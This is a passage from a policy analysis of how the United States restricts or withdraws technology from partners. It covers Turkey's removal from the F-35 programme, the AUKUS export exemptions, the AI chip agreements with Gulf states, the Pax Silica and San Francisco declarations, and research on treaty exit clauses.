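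Staff from the American embassy in Copenhagen later visit the depot, normally once a year. They check the missiles' serial numbers against their own list and inspect the locks, guards and records. If Denmark wants to give the missiles away, it has to ask the State Department. Denmark and the Netherlands asked to give their F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and Washington approved in August 2023. Denmark needed this approval even though it had owned some of the aircraft for about 40 years.

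The United States learns from these visits where a weapon is and how well its owner guards it, but much less about how the owner uses it in a war. The response to misuse also depends on politics. In 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus with American weapons that it had received for self-defence and NATO purposes. President Ford wanted to keep supplying a valuable ally, but Congress imposed an arms embargo from February 1975. Turkey responded by halting most American operations at bases and listening stations on its territory. Congress agreed to lift the last of the embargo in 1978, although Turkish troops were still in Cyprus, where they remain today.

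### A partner that also made the parts

By its next serious arms dispute with Washington, Turkey was much more closely tied to the American defence industry. The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries, including Turkey, which joined in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 components, including sections of the central fuselage, landing gear and cockpit displays, and had an estimated 6 to 7 percent of the programme's industrial work, according to *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026). President Erdogan has said that Turkey invested $1.4 billion.

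Turkey also wanted long-range air defences. It negotiated for years to buy the American Patriot system, but the two governments could not agree on price or on how much of the technology Turkish companies would receive. In December 2017 Turkey signed a contract for the Russian S-400 instead, reportedly worth about $2.5 billion.

The Pentagon objected because the S-400's radars could collect data that might help Russia detect the F-35. A stealth aircraft's shape and coatings weaken but don't eliminate its radar echo, which varies in strength with the radar's frequency and the angle of view. If Turkey regularly flew F-35s near its own S-400s, the radars could record the same aircraft from many angles, and the operators would know exactly where it was each time. Russia might then obtain the recordings through its technicians or the system's software and learn how to find other countries' F-35s.

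Turkish officials replied that they would keep the S-400 separate from NATO's networks, and proposed a joint technical group to study the risk. They also pointed out that F-35s already flew within range of Russian radars elsewhere, and that Greece, another NATO member, had the S-300, an older Russian system. The comparison with Greece was awkward for Washington, but Greece did not have F-35s at the time. The argument about other Russian radars was weaker, since a radar operator learns far less from occasional distant sightings of an aircraft on an unknown course than from repeated flights on known courses.

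### From warnings to removal

Washington gave Turkey plenty of warning. Congress restricted F-35 deliveries in a defence law in the summer of 2018, and in December the State Department approved a possible sale of Patriots as an alternative to the S-400. On 1 April 2019 the Pentagon stopped sending Turkey equipment for its F-35s. On 6 June Patrick Shanahan, the acting Defense Secretary, wrote to the Turkish defence minister that Turkey would lose its place in the programme unless it gave up the S-400 by 31 July. Turkey thus had a stated reason, a way to avoid the penalty and about eight weeks to act. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes, and its foreign customers had no warning.

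The first S-400 parts landed near Ankara on 12 July. Five days later the White House announced that Turkey was out.

Washington made the decision because American officials judged that equipment Turkey had bought from Russia would expose the F-35 in future. It did not base the decision on a breach of either NATO agreement or of the rules on retransfer, and Turkey had not passed on an American secret. The episode shows that keeping written promises gives a partner little protection when the supplier is free to reassess the risk. It also helps explain why suppliers insist on that freedom, since a rule against retransfer would not have stopped Turkey from installing a Russian radar.

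Turkey kept all its rights as a NATO member, including its seat in NATO's councils, and remained a party to the agreements of 1964 and 1997. NATO has no procedure for expelling a member, but the United States could withhold the F-35 without one.

### The sanctions of 2020

In 2017 Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, which requires the President to impose sanctions on anyone who makes a significant purchase from Russia's arms industry. President Trump delayed for 17 months after Turkey received its first S-400 delivery. Congress was about to require the sanctions through the annual defence bill when the administration imposed them on 14 December 2020.

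The administration chose fairly narrow measures. The main one was a ban on American export licences for the Presidency of Defence Industries, the agency that buys most of Turkey's weapons. The administration also restricted the agency's access to loans and froze any American assets of the agency's head and three other officials. Turkish companies could still get licences in their own names, and the Turkish air force could still buy American equipment through government-to-government sales.

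Congress had meanwhile blocked F-35 transfers to Turkey through a separate law, Section 1245 of the defence act for the 2020 financial year. Newdick explains that the ban applies while Turkey possesses or operates the S-400. Even if Turkey gives up the system, the administration must certify this to Congress and then wait before transferring the aircraft. Turkey therefore faces two legal obstacles, and removing one would not remove the other.

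### What each side paid

Turkey lost its planned F-35 fleet and its share of the manufacturing. When the Pentagon announced the removal, it estimated that Turkish industry would miss more than $9 billion of work over the life of the programme. Turkish pilots had been training on the finished aircraft in the United States, but Turkey never took them home, and in 2020 the US Air Force arranged to buy eight jets built for Turkey. To fill the gap, Newdick reports, Ankara won American approval in 2024 for 40 new F-16s, although progress has been slow, and ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons. It is also developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which has had difficulties with its engine supply.

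The United States expected to spend $500–600 million on finding and qualifying new suppliers. It could not replace the Turkish firms quickly, so they kept supplying parts for almost three years, until their contracts had largely run out in 2022, even though Turkey could not have the aircraft. Being a supplier only gave Turkey time, because other firms could eventually make every part. In the Five Eyes, by contrast, a well-placed listening station is hard to replace.

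The timing helped Washington a great deal, because Turkey was not yet flying F-35s from its own bases. Owners depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If Turkey had already had the jets, an American cut-off would have made them less useful only over months, and Russia could have studied them in the meantime. The F-35 programme office denied in 2025 that the aircraft has a "kill switch". In that respect an exported fighter is closer to a copy of a model's weights than to hosted access, although a copy of the weights needs no spare parts from its developer.

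### Where Turkey stands in December 2026

Trump, whose administration removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, has spent much of 2026 trying to bring it back. On 7 July, at the time of the NATO summit in Ankara, he said that he would lift the 2020 sanctions and might sell Turkey the F-35 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*, 2026). Three days later the Turkish foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, still hoped for a result soon on lifting the sanctions (The Straits Times, *Turkey says it hopes to achieve result on lifting U.S. sanctions soon*, 2026). At the end of November the two countries' defence ministers again discussed how to remove them.

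On 1 December Trump told reporters that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s and that the United States would get Turkey the F-35s. The Turkish defence ministry did not immediately confirm this (Holland and Pamuk 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). The State Department then told Newdick that the American position had not changed and that Turkey cannot acquire the aircraft while it has the S-400s. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, said the United States would have to verify any transfer first.

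The Turkish defence minister, Yasar Guler, has reportedly said that Turkey is ready to give up ownership of the missiles and wants to settle the matter before 2027. Nobody has publicly named a country to take them. Saudi Arabia had seemed a possibility until the Greek defence minister said that his Saudi counterpart had ruled it out. Turkey is also discussing what to do with the missiles with Russia, whose consent it may need to meet the American condition because arms exporters commonly keep a say over resale.

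Members of both parties in Congress oppose any deal that lets Turkey keep the Russian system, according to ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026). So a President who wants to restore the aircraft cannot do it by sending a letter, as Commerce did to restore Fable 5. A cut-off written into statute is more predictable for both sides and much harder to undo.

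Removing Turkey from the programme achieved the immediate aim of keeping the F-35 away from the S-400, but it was far less effective as pressure. Turkey accepted delivery of the S-400 despite the warnings and has kept it for seven years. If it now gives the system up, that will be partly because it was offered the aircraft it lost and because the American president is friendlier. India and New Zealand also held out for years after their cut-offs, and neither gave up the policy that had provoked Washington.

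### Trade without licences: Australia and Britain

Most allies still need American permission for each item. A US company normally needs a State Department licence to export anything on the US Munitions List, the government's list of military goods and know-how. Canada has long had a partial exemption. Since 1 September 2024 Australia and Britain have had a broader one, which grew out of AUKUS, their 2021 pact with the United States to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and develop military technology together.

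As a condition, Congress required the State Department to certify that each country had export controls comparable to the American ones and gave American exporters similar relief. In April 2024 the department told Congress that it could not yet certify this. It certified both countries in August, after they had changed their rules.

Australia made the larger change. Under a law passed that March, a person needs a permit to share controlled military technology with many foreigners even inside Australia, much as under the American deemed-export rule. University researchers feared this would obstruct ordinary work with foreign colleagues, and the government added an exception for fundamental research. Australia in effect accepted American-style controls on its own laboratories in return for easier access to American goods.

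To use the exemption, Australian and British companies, universities and agencies must enrol as "authorized users" and be vetted by the State Department. They must keep records of what they receive, and they still need American consent to send an item outside the three countries. The diplomats at Evian in 2026 left open whether "trusted partners" would be countries or companies, whereas under AUKUS a country must qualify first, and then each organisation within it.

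Some goods and know-how still need a licence because they are on an Excluded Technologies List. Broadly, it includes:

- longer-range missiles and related items that the United States has promised other governments to control
- nuclear weapons technology and naval nuclear propulsion
- chemical and biological agents
- sensitive methods of making aircraft and ships harder to detect, and of defeating such methods
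- some source code and manufacturing know-how.

Australian critics complained that the list covered some of the technologies AUKUS was supposed to share. Washington had reasons for much of the list. Missile exports fall under an international control regime, and the United States shares submarine propulsion through a separate agreement with its own safeguards. Congress softened the effect by requiring decisions on AUKUS licence applications within 30 days for government programmes and 45 days for other trade.

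The exemption is an American regulation, and no treaty obliges Washington to keep it. The State Department may suspend its arms export rules, in whole or in part, in the interest of security or foreign policy, without showing that the partner broke a promise. If it suspended the exemption, an Australian manufacturer would have to apply for licences again, while the controls Australia adopted to qualify would stay in force until its parliament repealed them.

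## Agreements on AI chips and the San Francisco Declaration

Washington's AI arrangements with other governments, most of which concern chips, are no firmer than its arms-export exemption for Australia and Britain. Developers need many thousands of specialised processors to train a frontier model, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Chips are also easier to control than models, because exporters can count chips and customs officers can stop them.

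### The tiers of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that applied worldwide. It tightened the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of certain closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the rule required export licences for most countries and set graded security standards for buyers who wanted the most advanced technology.

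Commerce sorted countries into three groups, which soon became known as tiers.

| Tier | Who was in it | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unlimited for companies based there |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia | A ceiling for each country, with more for approved data-centre companies |
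| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Practically none |

A tier 2 country was limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the company's leading model in 2023, through the end of 2027. Its government could double that limit by signing an arrangement with the United States to align their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy. A company that met high security standards could apply separately for much larger amounts. The United States was offering a specific amount of access in return for specific commitments, which it has seldom done for AI since.

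The US Commerce Department assigned the tiers without negotiating them. It put ten members of the European Union in the top group and left out the rest, although goods move freely within the EU. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, faced the same ceiling as countries with no American alliance.

The control on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted models with published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one. As open models improved, more closed models would become exempt, so officials would not restrict a model when anyone could already download a better one.

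The control did not cover hosted access, but *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the American law firm Gibson Dunn, described the framework as groundwork for broad controls on frontier models. It predicted that the concerns behind the framework would also motivate Trump's officials. The prediction was right, but when those officials acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, they used a different legal tool.

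### A withdrawal without a repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. According to Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks, the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Nvidia had also objected to the rule.

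The diplomatic complaint was fair, but the opponents' claim that the rule's limits would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers was weak in 2025. A month after the announcement, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China.

Commerce had announced a repeal but had not carried it out. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the department had not said what would happen to the control on weights. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that a blanket order not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect and that companies relying on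 the press release had taken on some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case over a violation.

The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce did not invoke it, and deleted it five months later.

An attempt to replace the tiers also failed. Commerce sent other departments a new draft in late February 2026, according to Republic World's *US Commerce Department Withdraws Planned Rule on AI Chip Exports* (2026). The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, and Commerce withdrew it on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that an unnamed official said only that the discussions had been preliminary. A government planning a data centre in those years had to invest without knowing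 which American rule would apply when the chips were due.

### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

On 15 May 2025, the day exporters had been due to start complying with the tiers, President Trump helped unveil plans in Abu Dhabi for an AI campus with five gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and American companies were to operate data centres there. Reuters reported that under a preliminary agreement the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, perhaps until 2027 or later. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would use the rest in their own data centres in the Emirates.

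That division helps the supplier keep control. If Microsoft runs the chips, the operator is an American company subject to American courts, and the Emirates gets a data centre on its territory and whatever computing power Microsoft sells there. G42's own chips belong to a foreign company whose links to China had long worried American officials. G42 had used Huawei equipment and promised to remove it to win American partners. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement on security practices and gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

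The United Arab Emirates made two main promises to the United States in 2025. It would invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those on its own soil, and it would bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of chips to users whom Washington has barred. That November, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of understanding called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The White House said the memorandum gave the kingdom access to leading American AI systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. The memorandum created no legal duty to supply those systems.

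The chips themselves needed licences, and on 19 November 2025 Commerce approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. For G42, that was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the preliminary agreement would have given it. Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its announcement did not specify them or say whether the companies must report who rents their computing power.

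| Instrument | Who makes the promises | Main terms | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Emirati partnership, May 2025 | The two governments | Matching investment in the United States; closer security rules | Political commitments |
| US–Saudi AI partnership, November 2025 | The two governments | Access to American systems; protection of American technology | Memorandum of understanding |
| Export approvals, November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 chips each; security and reporting duties | Enforceable under American export law |
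| Microsoft–G42 agreement, April 2024 | The two companies | Security practices, with assurances to both governments | Contract |

The strictest duties thus fall on companies. If G42 broke a condition of its approval, Commerce could punish G42 without accusing the Emirati government of anything, which makes enforcement easier for both governments. But the approvals give the Emirati government no rights, so it benefits from G42's good record only if Washington chooses to give it credit.

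The 35,000 figure is a limit on purchases, not a count of deliveries. American law keeps information about individual export licences confidential, so outsiders learn what has arrived only if a company or government announces it. Microsoft, which has disclosed more than most, said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration, and that in September it had received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Only the first of these figures counts installed chips, since the second is the amount Microsoft was permitted to ship. The preliminary figure of 500,000 a year was neither a count of installed chips nor a licensed amount. Official figures do not show how many of the chips approved for G42 and Humain had reached the Gulf by late 2026.

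### Pax Silica and its promise of access

Washington's broadest AI partnership began on 12 December 2025, when Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, signed a declaration with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) describes Pax Silica as an American-led initiative to build a secure supply chain for silicon, the material most chips are made from. The initiative covers critical minerals, factories, energy and data centres. Qatar, the Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

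According to a text that the Government of Lithuania has published, apparently the founding declaration, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technology shaping the AI economy. The full stack would normally include models as well as chips. The G7 delegations also used the term "trusted partners" at Evian when they asked for an exemption from the American controls.

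The promise failed its first test six months after the founding ceremony, when Commerce barred every foreign person from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including the citizens of all six founding partners. A promise to "endeavor" does not rule out such an order, and the signatories had not defined a trusted partner or set up a way to complain. Commerce did not have to consult the State Department, which managed Pax Silica, before writing the order.

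Governments kept joining during the dispute, including the EU on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By the end of that month's summit, the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, and 35 economies had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and missing Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best group available for this work.

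In the June statement, the governments committed to favouring growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The State Department published the list of signatories on 26 June, the day Commerce restored Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Partners had thus made the United States a promise about their own AI laws without receiving any assurance about the models. An agreement that linked access to safety duties, such as testing models and reporting misuse, would require a different kind of commitment from them.

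### What ten governments signed in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a Pax Silica retreat convened by Helberg. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia did not sign, although its company Humain has the same chip allowance as the Emirati company G42. Canada and New Zealand, both Five Eyes members, did not sign either. According to the Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026), the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. The same report added that some EU members feared that broad American rules would limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

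According to the fullest press account, Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and called for stronger enforcement of their own national rules. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy networks and digital platforms.

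The declaration's definition of sensitive technology is broad enough to cover model weights, since they are software and an obvious target for theft. A government could therefore cite the declaration to justify tighter security at a data centre that hosts an American model, but not to demand the model itself, because the signatories wrote these provisions to keep technology away from outsiders.

The press accounts report only general language on access. The signatories stressed "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and wanted diversified supply chains so that countries would keep access to critical technologies. None of the accounts mentions hosted access to frontier models, early access for testers like Britain's AISI, or notice before a supplier cuts off a service. A supplier could even use the words "mutually beneficial" to justify a refusal, by arguing that a particular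 form of access does not benefit it.

The signatories also proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure hubs for investment and supply
- the security and resilience of AI technology.

The security group seems the most natural place for partners to discuss model access within Pax Silica, although adoption also depends on a reliable supply of models. Such a group could, for example, agree on a common standard for protecting weights without new legislation. But the governments had only proposed the groups, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that they left open how to carry out their commitments.

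The declaration is not binding. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation without treaty-like obligations. 凤凰网 points out that the governments have also not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or a binding joint export regime. So each signatory still decides for itself what to control and whom to supply. The declaration's immediate purpose was partly diplomatic. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) interpreted it as a message to China four days before a US-China summit in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive groups in AI.

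Pax Silica has some funding, though how much is unclear. In March the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million, mainly for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids, with up to $50 million for each award, for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama and use cryptography to verify shipments and AI to pick out risky ones. Bureaucracy Times found that the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, which may be a clerical matter, and by mid-November it could not verify that anyone had won the contract. If the system works, it would be the closest thing in Pax Silica to a safeguard, but it would track only containers, and model weights can leave a country over a network.

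The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 10 November (Government.nl, 2026) deals with frontier models more directly. Its signatories state that the risks and opportunities of these models are global and that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. They want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", but this aim gives no government a claim to a particular model.

### Conditions, checks and withdrawal

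The January 2025 tiers set the clearest conditions of any of these arrangements. They stated what a government had to do to double its chip ceiling and which security standards a company had to meet. Since Commerce withdrew the tiers, governments' public promises to each other have mostly covered investment, supply chains and general protection of technology. None of these promises commits a government to stop its companies from distilling an American model, to report misuse or to share test results. If another dispute like that of June 2026 arose, Washington would have no agreed standard for exempting a careful partner.

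Commerce can check chips reasonably well. It can compare a company's reports with the licence and, if the host government allows it, send officers to see whether the chips are in the building. But Commerce cannot tell from a chip's location who is using it, which is why it wrote its November 2026 rule on remote access. The San Francisco signatories set up no inspections or regular reporting, so one government cannot formally establish whether another is enforcing its rules.

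The terms on *withdrawal* entirely favour the supplier. Under the export regulations, Commerce may revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice. Licences also normally expire after four years, so a Gulf company building a data centre for longer use will need further approvals. The Emirates has some informal influence because Washington would not want to lose its promised investment in American data centres, but the United States has made no public commitment to consult the Emirates before stopping supplies or to compensate it.

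Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so revoking an export licence would stop new deliveries and support but would not turn off chips already delivered. In June 2026 an Emirati ministry with access to chips in Abu Dhabi could have kept running any open-weight model on them, but not Fable 5.

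## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the cases so far, the United States was a supplier and kept some way to stop supplying. The cases differ in how much it had promised, who else had a say, and how much warning the partner got. The table compares seven of them. For the Five Eyes, it gives the US-British terms in the published papers, which end in 1961, and then the outcome for New Zealand.

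| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Britain's model testing | India, 1963 agreement | Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Five Eyes | Turkey and the F-35 | AI chips for the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | No agreement between governments | Non-binding memoranda; developers' consent | Binding agreement | Binding agreements; the Saudi one not yet in force | Secret agreement between two boards | Place in a joint programme, alongside binding NATO agreements | Political commitments; export licences for companies |
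| Who approves | Commerce Department | Developers and, in practice, the White House | Nuclear regulator for each export; the President can overrule it | President, after review by Congress; then the regulator for each export | The two boards; the originator for passing anything on | Pentagon and State Department; Congress can block | Commerce Department |
| Conditions | None on allies | Statements of intent | Peaceful use; American fuel only | Emirates: no enrichment. Saudi Arabia: only if both governments agree | Common security rules; no commercial use without consent | Protection; agreed uses only | Security and reporting duties |
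| Checks | The company's own monitoring | None between governments | Inspection, by the IAEA from 1971 | IAEA inspection | Liaison officers inside each other's agencies | Visits by American staff | Company reports |
| Retransfer | No rule between governments | Contracts limit what the testers share | American consent, an export condition from 1978 | American consent | Originator's consent | American consent | Terms not public |
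| Grounds for withdrawal | Risk of foreign military use | Wish to test at home first | Breach of safeguards; from 1978, refusal of full inspection | Listed conduct, or refusal of a licence | Either side's own interests | Risk from a Russian radar | Commerce's judgement |
| Notice | About 90 minutes, to the company | None | Time to correct a breach; about two years under the 1978 law | None needed to refuse a licence | None | A deadline eight weeks ahead | None needed |
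| Outcome of withdrawal | Controls lifted after 18 days | Access back within weeks | France took over; India kept its weapons programme | No cut-off so far | New Zealand lost military intelligence for 24 years and kept its policy | Still excluded after seven years | No known cut-off |

Most of the partners that lost access had not broken a rule about protecting or passing on what they received. India's 1974 test did not breach the Tarapur agreement, Turkey had not leaked F-35 secrets, and New Zealand had turned away a ship. Britain's testers had done nothing to cause their loss of access. These partners lost access because American officials or Congress saw a new risk or objected to one of the partner's other policies. The clearest punishment for a broken promise is the arms embargo that Congress imposed in 1975, after Turkey used American weapons in Cyprus.

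### Discretion over each transfer

The supplier nearly always keeps discretion over each transfer. Even after a nuclear agreement is approved, the regulator must license each export, and an American official must judge each release of military secrets to a NATO ally. The US Commerce Department decides on AI chip exports company by company. Britain's testers depended on the developer to decide on access again each time it finished a model.

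The Five Eyes fit this claim worst. The United States gave up the right to decide alone to withhold results from Britain, but kept that right towards Canada, which had less to offer in return. So a supplier seems to give up discretion when it needs something from the partner that it can't easily get elsewhere.

The United States promised all the fuel the Tarapur station needed, which makes the agreement look like another exception, but the exports still required a licence, and Congress changed the conditions for getting one.

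Washington has sometimes assessed a partner's whole system once instead of reviewing each request, as it did for arms exports to Australia and Britain and for the reprocessing of Japan's spent fuel. That made supply more predictable, but Washington still chose who qualified.

### How much is withdrawn, and for how long

Suppliers usually withdraw only part of what a close ally receives. Signals intelligence largely kept flowing to Britain during the quarrel of 1973 and to New Zealand after 1985. Turkey stayed in NATO and won approval for new F-16s. In June 2026 Commerce barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models but did not restrict the company's older ones.

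The claim is weaker on reversal. Turkey fits it worst, because it lost the aircraft and its share of the manufacturing and has recovered neither in the seven years since. New Zealand did get its intelligence back, but only after 24 years, which is too long for the restoration to look like the correction of a hasty decision.

The quickest reversals came where the executive had acted alone. The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days, Ukraine lost American intelligence for about a week in 2025, and Britain's testers regained access 17 days after the public learned of the White House's request. Cut-offs that Congress wrote into law lasted longer. The Turkish arms embargo lasted about three years, and India went 28 years between its last American fuel and its new agreement. To end such a cut-off, a President needs Congress's cooperation or has to meet conditions it has set. New Zealand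 is the exception, since the executive branch imposed that cut-off and kept it for decades.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* describes a similar pattern, in which many leading regional powers that quit an international organisation later return with little changed, having found that an imperfect organisation was better than none. The comparison with suppliers is loose, because a regional power returns for the benefits of membership, whereas a supplier that cuts off a small ally may lose very little.

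### When the partner can buy elsewhere

How a rival supplier affects a cut-off depends on the cut-off's purpose. If the supplier wants the partner to change a policy, a rival makes it easier for the partner to hold out. India, which had fuel from France, is the clearest example. It conceded only after the other exporting countries had adopted the American rule.

New Zealand is the worst fit for the claim that governments are more likely to concede when they have fewer other suppliers. It had no other source for much of the American military intelligence it lost, or for the defence guarantee that Washington suspended, yet it kept its ban on nuclear-armed ships. It still received signals intelligence, which must have made the loss easier to bear. China also fits poorly, because it could buy from other sellers but still made a promise on nuclear exports that Washington had been seeking. The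 value a government places on the disputed policy probably matters more than the number of sellers.

If the supplier wants to keep a technology out of the wrong hands, the partner's politics matter less. Removing Turkey from the F-35 program kept the aircraft away from the Russian radars, whatever Ankara decided next, because no other country sold it. If Anthropic is right that weaker models also had the abilities described in the Amazon report, the June order did much less to keep those abilities from an adversary.

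### Formal text and the speed of withdrawal

The AI cases suggest that formal legal text slows withdrawal and that a government can stop an informal arrangement overnight. Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes, and the White House cut off Britain's testers with only a request. Treaties with notice clauses can bind a government for much longer. When the United States first decided to leave the Paris climate agreement, in June 2017, the terms kept it in until 4 November 2020. Because of that delay, the country was out for only 107 days before a new president brought it back.

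A notice period also gives a government time to change its mind before it leaves. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may revoke its notice until the day it takes effect. The Gambia and South Africa both gave notice that they were leaving the International Criminal Court and then revoked it (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*).

UKUSA fits the claim worst. Committees signed it in secret and either party could end it at once, yet it has lasted 80 years. American and British agencies depend on each other's work, so ending it would do both great harm. A long notice period could hardly give them much more reason to stay.

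India's experience shows, conversely, that a formal agreement does not guarantee supply. The Tarapur promise delayed the cutoff, but American fuel deliveries stopped while the agreement was still in force.

The distinction between ending an agreement and stopping supply also applies to the other cases. The United States is not known to have used a notice clause to withdraw access in any of the seven cases. It cut off Britain's testers and Turkey without ending or amending the agreements those countries had signed. A formal agreement slows a cut-off only if it covers the deliveries themselves.

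### What research on treaty exit finds

A withdrawal clause lets a party leave an agreement for good, while an escape clause lets it suspend its duties for a time and remain a party. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied both in a random sample of bilateral and multilateral agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn from the United Nations' treaty register. In the opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, Koremenos reports that the average agreement has a withdrawal clause and no escape clause.

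UKUSA and NATO's 1997 agreement on secrets both let a party leave, but neither has a procedure for suspension. Suppliers mostly wanted a suspension, so they improvised one, with no agreed rules on what justified it or how long it could last. India's 2008 agreement, which provides for consultations and requires reasons, comes closest of the texts in these cases to filling that gap.

The notice periods written into most of the cases are ordinary. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a four-month notice period would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*, so roughly seven in ten set a longer period. India's 2008 agreement and NATO's 1997 agreement, at a year each, and the British technology deal, at 180 days, also exceed four months. UKUSA is unusual in having no notice period.

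Koremenos also found that longer notice periods are more common where each party would gain by cheating while the others keep their promises. The cases support this only in part. NATO members accepted a year's notice, but the two founding Five Eyes powers accepted none, even though a partner in an intelligence pact could gain a lot by cheating.

Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that agreements among many states are more likely than two-party ones to be easy to leave. The written terms of the cases here show the opposite pattern. Either party can leave UKUSA at once, while NATO's 1964 agreement on nuclear secrets ends only if every member consents. But the main loss from leaving UKUSA would be the intelligence itself, which exit clauses don't reflect.

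Most treaties do not require a departing state to give *grounds* for leaving. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, reviewed the model clauses that international bodies publish for treaty drafters and found that the great majority require no justification. Arms control treaties are the main exception. They typically allow a state to leave only if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but they let that state decide whether this has happened. Finke examined eight well-known arms control and environmental treaties, or groups of treaties, and found that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty.

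In these cases, the supplier usually judged for itself whether it had grounds to withhold supply. Commerce decided there was a risk of foreign military use, and the Pentagon decided that the S-400 endangered the F-35. Even where a statute lists conduct that ends nuclear exports, the exports stop only if the President finds that such conduct occurred.

States use exit clauses, though not often for any one treaty. Helfer used records from the United Nations and other bodies to count 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member through exit. Older treaties had lost members more often (14 percent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949), perhaps because some had become obsolete. These figures undercount exits because Helfer left out threats, notices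 that a state later took back, and treaties without an exit clause.

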